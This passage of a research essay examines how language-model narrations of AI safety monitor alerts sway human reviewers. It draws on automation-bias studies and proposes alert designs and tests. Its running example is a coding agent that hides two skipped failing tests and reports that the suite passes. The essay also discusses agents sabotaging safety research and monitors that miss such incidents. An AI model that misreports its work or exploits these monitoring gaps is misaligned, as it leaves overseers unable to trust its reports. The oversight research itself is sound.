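Medicine offers better evidence on how professionals respond to a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

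Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the flawed advice had no effect on those cases, it lowered the reasoning score by an average of about 23 points in the other three. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did. Every physician had access to ChatGPT's recommendations, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

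In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw a language model's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The physicians were much more likely to give up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the model's wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. They also adopted correct advice 77% of the time when a citation seemed to support it, compared with 34% when none did. However, the physicians judged the support themselves, so some may have rated a citation as supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

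Paying attention to citations was reasonable. Based on the published figures, about 85% of the model's right answers and 46% of its wrong ones had at least one citation that seemed to support them, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. That is useful evidence, but too weak to justify abandoning a well-founded judgment. A reviewer who finds that a narration's quotations match the transcript has similarly limited evidence that the narration is correct.

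The measured rate of automation bias depends on which decisions researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts used AI advice to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But in many of the 560 they could not have made that error, because the AI was right or they were already wrong. In 17 of 736 decisions in the dermatology study, or 2%, physicians abandoned a right answer when the model was wrong. They had only 48 chances to make this error, and they made it in 35% of them.

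Experience makes reviewers less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but doesn't fully protect them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system.

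None of these studies separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it accompanies. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that most research on physicians and language models has neglected this question.

### Reviewing a coding agent's work

An experiment with programmers comes closer to the payment case, although it involved no narration. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was faulty but passed the automated checks. In another two, the fault made the checks fail. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

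They fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that the checks had missed. When they failed to fix a fault, 79% of the confidence ratings they gave for the code meeting all the requirements were 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who found the fault had spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who did not (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8). Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

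A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failed task and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Passing checks falsely reassured these programmers even without a written explanation. In the payment case, the agent's report that the test suite passes could falsely reassure the engineer in the same way. A narration that repeats the report as fact would then give the reviewer the same false reassurance.

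### What differs for AI safety alerts

Real incidents are much rarer among AI safety alerts than attacks were in Microsoft's trial. In that trial, 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right, but only 8% of the flags in the queue described earlier are true. In laboratory studies where at most half of the alarms were valid, most participants left many unanswered. They did this much less when they could check whether an alarm was valid. Reviewers of AI alerts may therefore dismiss true flags more readily than the analysts dismissed true "malicious" verdicts.

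When true cases are rare, reviewers also uphold more false flags for each true one they find. If reviewers had the control group's skill and criterion, they would uphold 75 of the queue's 90 true flags and 350 of its 999 false ones. With the Aware group's rates for cleared emails, they would uphold 49 true flags and 140 false ones. Both results are poor, and changing the criterion would not improve them much unless d′ also improved.

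The harm from false reassurance is harder to judge when incidents are rare. In Microsoft's trial, one in twenty emails that the agent cleared was an attack, which gave the break-even value of about 14. If only one cleared transcript in 1,000 contains misconduct and the error rates stay the same, the figure rises to about 720. A company would then have to decide whether catching one incident is worth more than correctly clearing 720 harmless transcripts. It probably isn't if the incident is a minor rule breach, but it may well be if an agent is sabotaging safety research.

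Reviewers of AI alerts may also learn about their mistakes late or never. An engineer whose agent is wrongly accused is likely to object, but sabotage may go unnoticed once a reviewer has closed the alert. Reviewers would then hear mostly about false accusations, which would push them further towards closing alerts. Singh's interviewees trusted AI more after visible successes and less after errors. If reviewers rarely discover a narrator's false reassurances, their trust in it could keep rising without good reason.

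Finally, there is often no settled answer to check the reviewer's decision against. Experts could tell whether an email in Microsoft's trial was phishing by examining its links and attachments. It is harder to settle whether the payment agent deceived the engineer, because "the suite passes" might be a lie, a careless summary or a normal way of reporting a run with skipped tests. Without reliable labels, a company can't calculate H, F or d′ for its reviewers.

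If the narration influenced the reviewers' decisions, using those decisions as labels will make the narrator seem more accurate than it is. Engineers who train the next monitor on the same labels could also build the narrator's mistakes into it. The deception probe might then learn to flag skipped tests because a language model once cited them to explain an alert that a fraudster's email had caused.

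## Alert displays that limit unfounded explanations, and how to test them

A company can prevent some of these errors by changing what the alert shows. Most changes restrict the narrator, for instance by fixing its wording, hiding the score from it, or showing its text only after the reviewer has reached a view. They cost money or take up reviewers' time, and few are supported by good evidence.

### A score with its track record

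The simplest display has no narration, so it can't contain an invented reason. It gives the score, the threshold, and how often flags with similar scores have proved true. For example, the payment alert might include the line "Of the last 300 flags that scored between 0.90 and 0.95, 4 were true." That line shows the reviewer that a score of 0.93 doesn't mean a 93% chance of deception.

Someone has to investigate those flags thoroughly, without a narrator's help, to produce such a record. If 4 of 300 investigated flags turn out to be true, the underlying rate of true flags is still uncertain, between about 0.4% and 3.4%, but the estimate is precise enough to guide a decision. At a rate of 4 in 300, reviewing a flag is worthwhile only if missing an incident is more than 75 times as bad as spending the time on a review, assuming the reviewer would recognise the incident.

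Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, used this kind of cost comparison to decide which of a language model's content moderation verdicts a person should check. Their system estimates the chance that a verdict is wrong from signals such as the probability the model gave its answer. The model answers with a code for "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". Cases with too little evidence go to a senior reviewer, and cases that the policy doesn't settle prompt a change to it. The payment case might well be coded "inconclusive definition", because a company may have no rule on how agents should report skipped tests. In their tests, having the model reason in writing before it answered inflated its confidence and harmed calibration.

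A bare score doesn't show the reviewer where to look. A reviewer who knows that 4 in 300 such flags are true, and has a long transcript to search, will probably close nearly all of them.

### Templates

A template is a fixed sentence with blanks that ordinary code fills in. From the agent-log table, it might produce this:

> This run scored 0.93, above the alert threshold of 0.90. Compared with an average run, fraud-related phrases in opened files raised the score most (8; average 1). Test runs before the final report lowered it (5; average 3), and skipped tests raised it slightly (2; average 0.5).

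Correct code won't reverse the direction of an attribution to fit common sense or add a remark about the agent's motives, but any error in the attributions will carry over into the text.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked nine AI experts and eleven laypeople to compare template explanations of loan and diabetes predictions with explanations from a language model. The ratings run from 1 to 5.

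| Quality rated | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP answers only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

The experts rated the templates more accurate and the language model's text better in every other respect. Laypeople rated the two about equally accurate overall. Most participants preferred the language model's answers, and laypeople preferred them even for the SHAP explanations, where the model made the most mistakes. A company that lets its reviewers choose the format may therefore end up with the less accurate one.

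The low score for SHAP answers probably overstates the problem. The researchers had flipped the SHAP chart so that positive bars always pointed to the good outcome, and the model sometimes used the bars' usual meaning instead. The experts also barely agreed about factual correctness. When the model only had to rephrase written background information, the experts rated it as accurate as the templates (4.60 and 4.52). Some of the templates were clumsily worded, so better writing might make them more useful without making them less accurate.

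### Checking the narration against the table

A company that wants more readable text can have a language model write it and software check it. A test of this approach by He and Martens used 100 explanations that an older DeepSeek model had written for predictions about exams, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. Each explanation covered the four features with the largest SHAP values. A language model extracted the rank, direction and value that the text gave for each feature, and ordinary code compared them with the SHAP table. The DeepSeek model then had two chances to revise its explanation.

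In the simplest version, the feedback named only the feature and the type of error, such as a wrong direction. Other versions added a critic, based on either fixed rules or a language model, that described how to correct the error. Some also had an editor that checked only how well the text flowed. The table gives the number of explanations, out of 100, that still had errors after the second revision. The starting number was 30 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the checking.

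| Model in every role | Error reports only | Rule-based critic | Language-model critic | Language-model critic and style editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 13 | 28 |

The critic helped the three weaker models most, while Claude and GPT-5 could usually work out the correction from an error report alone. The style editor undid most of the improvement. It sometimes suggested grouping similar features together, which put them in the wrong order, or reversing a direction to match common sense. A company that wants to polish its narrations should do so before the final check.

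The checker was often at fault in the errors that remained. It had trouble ranking features whose effect the text described as "slight" or "minor", so it reported errors in explanations that were arguably correct. When five models voted on how to interpret each text, only one of Claude's explanations still counted as wrong. Missed errors are harder to rule out, because He and Martens measured the final errors with the same kind of check that had guided the revisions. They did not study missed errors, which they considered rare because an earlier validation had found none.

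This check can't catch a narrator's assumptions, which is a more serious problem for alerts. One corrected explanation still attributes a football team's 22 fouls to "poor discipline", although the table gives only the number of fouls and their effect on the prediction. A stricter checker could reject every sentence that doesn't restate a row of the table, but the remaining text would be little different from a template.

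### Linking claims to passages

Templates and critics both need named features, which a probe on activations doesn't have. Passages in the transcript are a good substitute. The software can require every claim in a narration to link to the exact lines that support it, and can remove claims without a valid link.

Designers of security systems have begun to do this. In the system that *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes, one component collects records in a numbered ledger without interpreting them. Another proposes an answer on whether the alert is true or false, and must cite the ledger entries that support it.

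*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports on an AI assistant in a working security team. The assistant once named a web address as suspicious, although the address was in neither the alert nor the output of any tool. A simple check for whether the address appeared in either place would have caught this error. The same check would have missed another error, in which the assistant called harmless traffic malicious and looked up a file fingerprint it had found through the alert. The fingerprint was real, but it came from a link to background information about a type of malware, and nothing connected it to the computer in question.

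A stronger test is to delete the cited passage and see whether the score changes. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) applied this test to a safety classifier that quotes the phrases behind each "unsafe" verdict. Deleting all these phrases lowered the average probability of "unsafe" from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. This is good evidence that the phrases mattered, but deleting the harmful words from a harmful request also makes it less harmful, so almost any competent classifier would lower its score. The test also covered only requests that really were unsafe, so it doesn't show whether the classifier quotes the right phrases when it raises a false alarm.

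The same test works on a probe. In the earlier SHAP example, the payment score fell to 0.09 without the fraudster's email but only to 0.85 without the skipped tests. The alert can report both scores without having a language model write an explanation. To get them, the company has to rerun the agent's model on each edited transcript, which takes a lot of compute for long tasks but is practical for the few alerts that reach a person.

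Finding the right passages in a long record is hard even for good models. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used ordinary code to sort a coding agent's record into linked groups of related actions before a language model read it. This helped most of the eight models they tested identify decisions that a user should check and find the evidence for them. On real coding sessions, one of their evidence scores rose for every model, but the best was still only 0.61 out of 1.

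Links may also help readers less than one would hope. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with twelve people, on how users check the work of a web-browsing agent. In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using a flowchart, a summary with citations, or a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found the most errors with the list and the fewest with the flowchart. Those who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

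In the third study, an interface that combined the lessons of the first two helped people find errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident, by 0.85 standard deviations. These figures are rough because the study had so few participants, but the rise in confidence is a reason to be careful with links.

The source a link points to also matters. In the first study, one participant relied on a log that recorded the agent adding three items to a shopping cart, when it had added only two. Similarly, a link to the payment agent's statement that "the suite passes" proves only that the agent wrote it. A link to the test program's output, which shows two skipped tests, is much better evidence.

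### A second opinion formed without the score

Even with links, a narrator can still look only for evidence that supports the flag. That is another reason to hide the score from the narrator and present its text as a second opinion. The prompt can ask whether the agent did anything the engineer should know about. It can also ask for both the innocent explanation and the worrying one, since presenting arguments for both sides worked best in the exam experiment.

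If the narrator must eventually see the score, it should commit to its evidence first. Tapwal and colleagues tested this with pairs of equally good summaries. Judges saw false labels for who had written each summary, chose between the two, and then saw the true labels. Those that gave an immediate verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for those that followed the locked-notes procedure described earlier.

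Part of this improvement comes from the judges' willingness to call a tie. Without labels, the judges that wrote notes first declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, while the others almost never did. Equal summaries give a judge no good reason to prefer either one, so any label can tip the choice. The effect may be smaller on transcripts that contain real evidence. The experiment used five small models and reported no margins of error.

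A second opinion requires a language model to read the transcript one extra time, and the opinion can be wrong. No published experiment appears to have tested whether reviewers treat a narration differently when it is labeled a second opinion. They may still read it as the reason the monitor raised the alert, especially if it is the only prose on the page.

### The payment alert rewritten

With the score, the evidence and the opinion kept apart, the payment alert might look like this:

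> The deception probe gave a score of 0.93 (review threshold 0.90). Of the last 300 flags that scored between 0.90 and 0.95, 4 were true. The score came from lines 212–219 of a sample email that the agent opened. Without the email, the score is 0.09. A language model that did not see the score gave this second opinion: The agent marked two failing tests as "skipped" (lines 1480 and 1493), then reported that the suite passes (line 1527) without mentioning the skipped tests. The transcript does not show why.

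Ordinary software produces the first two parts, so they contain no invented reasons. From them, the engineers can see that their probe reacted to a fictional fraudster. The third part gives the reviewer a real problem to investigate, without attributing its discovery to the probe. The display leaves out the original narration's claim that the agent knew the repair was incomplete, because no line in the transcript supports it.

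This version takes longer to read and is less satisfying because it doesn't give one overall explanation. Reviewers may also find it odd that the monitor and the language model respond to different parts of the transcript. A short note in their training could explain that this often happens with false flags.

### Recording the reviewer's judgement first

The software could also hide the second opinion until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, but the evidence suggests that people often don't stand by an answer they have committed to. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, participants made their own decisions first, yet those who then talked to GPT-4 usually gave up correct decisions when the AI was wrong. The physicians who answered dermatology questions also gave their own answers first, and many still abandoned correct ones.

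The main benefit is that the company gets a record of what reviewers thought before and after they read the narration, so it can count how often the narration corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. Disagreements also deserve another look. In the security team that used an AI assistant, the assistant and the analyst gave opposite verdicts on seven tickets, and only one was a clear error by the assistant. Finally, the first judgements are safer labels for training the next monitor because the narrator had no influence on them.

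Reviewers who must read the transcript unaided lose most of the time that a narration would save them. A company could reduce this loss by requiring an unaided first judgement on only a random tenth of alerts. A team that reviews about 50 agent runs a week would then make about five such judgements a week, or about 260 a year.

### Hiding what the model has cleared

A company can withhold the alerts that a language model judges harmless instead of showing them to reviewers with a reassuring narration. Microsoft's phishing agent already works this way, and Bono recommends this approach. It saves reviewers a great deal of time, and false reassurances can't mislead them because they never see any. However, no one can then catch the agent's mistakes.

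The trial's figures suggest that analysts would gain more from seeing the cleared emails than Bono argues. Bono expects little benefit because analysts usually agree with the agent anyway. Suppose the agent catches 80 of 100 attacks and wrongly clears the other 20. If analysts confirm 88% of the 80, they catch about 70. Analysts in the trial who saw wrongly cleared emails still recognised 54% of them as attacks, so showing them everything would catch about 11 more. They would have to read five times as many emails, which may be worthwhile for catching sabotage by an AI agent even if it isn't for ordinary phishing.

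In the earlier example of an invented queue of 1,089 flags, the narrator that hadn't seen the scores reported misconduct in about 172 flags, 72 of them true. If reviewers read only those, they would miss 18 true flags among the other 917. The company's records would still look excellent, because they would show that 42% of the reviewed flags were true and would not show the 18 that were missed.

A random audit can reveal the problem. If reviewers read about 140 of the 917 hidden transcripts, they have a 95% chance of getting at least one of the 18, though they still have to recognise it. They shouldn't see the narrator's verdict, since it could mislead them too. When misses are rarer, reviewers have to read more transcripts. If they find no misconduct in 3,000 hidden transcripts, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 contain it. Planted incidents, like those in Anthropic's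 red-teaming exercise, require fewer transcripts but may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Swapping the scores

A company can test, without reviewers, how readily its narrator justifies a score. The company has the narrator explain the same transcript in two separate conversations, once with a score of 0.93 and once with a score of 0.12, and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. If the narrator reports misconduct only with the high score, its conclusion came from the score.

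Suppose the company does this with 200 transcripts that investigators have found harmless. Someone who can't see which score the narrator received then decides whether each narration alleges misconduct. If 45% of narrations allege it with the high score and 15% with the low one, the difference in score alone raises the rate by 30 percentage points, give or take about 6. The test should also include real incidents, to count how many the narrator describes as harmless when the score is low.

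Tapwal and colleagues used a fuller set of conditions that would suit this test well. Their judges saw each pair of texts with no labels, the true labels, swapped labels, or a badge that looked credible but meant nothing. In a fifth condition, they saw the swapped labels first and then the true ones. For an alert, the empty badge could be a note that the monitor has passed its annual inspection. If the narrator's explanations become more accusing when this note is added, the narrator is responding to signs of authority.

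The results need to be broken down by whether the narrator would have agreed with the score anyway. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) found that a model's explanations with and without the correct label in the prompt were about 92% similar. But it compared only cases the model had answered correctly without the label, where the model had little need to invent reasons. The useful cases are those in which the narrator's assessment without a score contradicts the score it is later given.

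A narrator that receives feature attributions needs the opposite test. Engineers shuffle the attribution tables among the transcripts, and each narration should change to match its new table. If it doesn't, the narrator is basing its explanation on the transcript, not on the evidence about the monitor.

The most direct test uses a simple monitor whose alerts have a known cause, such as a program that only counts fraud-related words. Engineers run it on transcripts that also contain more dramatic material, like skipped tests, and count how often the narration names the fraud-related words. All of these tests take only a few hundred or a few thousand model calls, so a company can repeat them whenever it changes the narrator or its prompt.

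### A trial with reviewers

Tests on the narrator alone can't establish whether its text changes decisions. For that, a company would need to assign reviewers at random to four groups, which all judge the same flags in similarly random orders:

- score only
- score and template
- score and a narration of the monitor's actual reasons
- score and a narration of another monitor's reasons

The second group shows whether accurate information about the monitor helps, and the third shows what free prose adds to it. The last two groups differ only in whether the narration is faithful to the monitor. In the payment case, one group would read about the fraudster's email and the other about the skipped tests. Both texts would describe the transcript correctly and be similar in length and quality. If the two groups accept flags equally often, reviewers are responding to a good explanation whether or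 not it is true of the monitor.

The test should include both true and false flags, and some narrations of real incidents should sound reassuring, since false reassurance did the most damage in Microsoft's trial. Researchers should measure more than reviewers' decisions, because an unfaithful narration can still lead to the right decision, as it did in the payment case. They should also ask reviewers which passage set off the monitor and how confident they are, and record whether they opened the transcript.

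The number of reviewers depends mainly on how small an effect the trial should detect. Let each person judge one critical item, a real incident that is easy to dismiss. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who miss it in two groups, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false positive in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Analysts without AI help missed 17% of the critical emails in Microsoft's trial. To detect a rise from 17% to 27%, each group needs

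7.84 × (0.1411 + 0.1971) / 0.01 ≈ 265 people

A trial with four groups needs about 1,060 people, or 265 per group. If the researchers compare each of the other groups with the score-only group and correct for three comparisons, the number per group rises to about 354. Microsoft's trial had just over 50 analysts in each of the two groups it compared. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 17% only if the rate reaches about 41%, so it could easily fail to detect an effect that would matter to a company.

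Finding 1,060 analysts who know how to review an AI agent's work would be much harder than paying them. Bono paid analysts between $35 and $85 for completing the task in good faith, or about $46 on average, so 1,060 would cost around $48,000.

The study would need fewer people if each person reviewed several critical items. With four items each, and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results on different items, about 106 people per group would be enough. But four real incidents among 25 flags would make the true rate at least 16%, twice that of the invented queue, and reviewers who keep finding incidents may start to expect them. The researchers could keep the true rate at 8% by giving each person 50 flags, which would roughly double the work.
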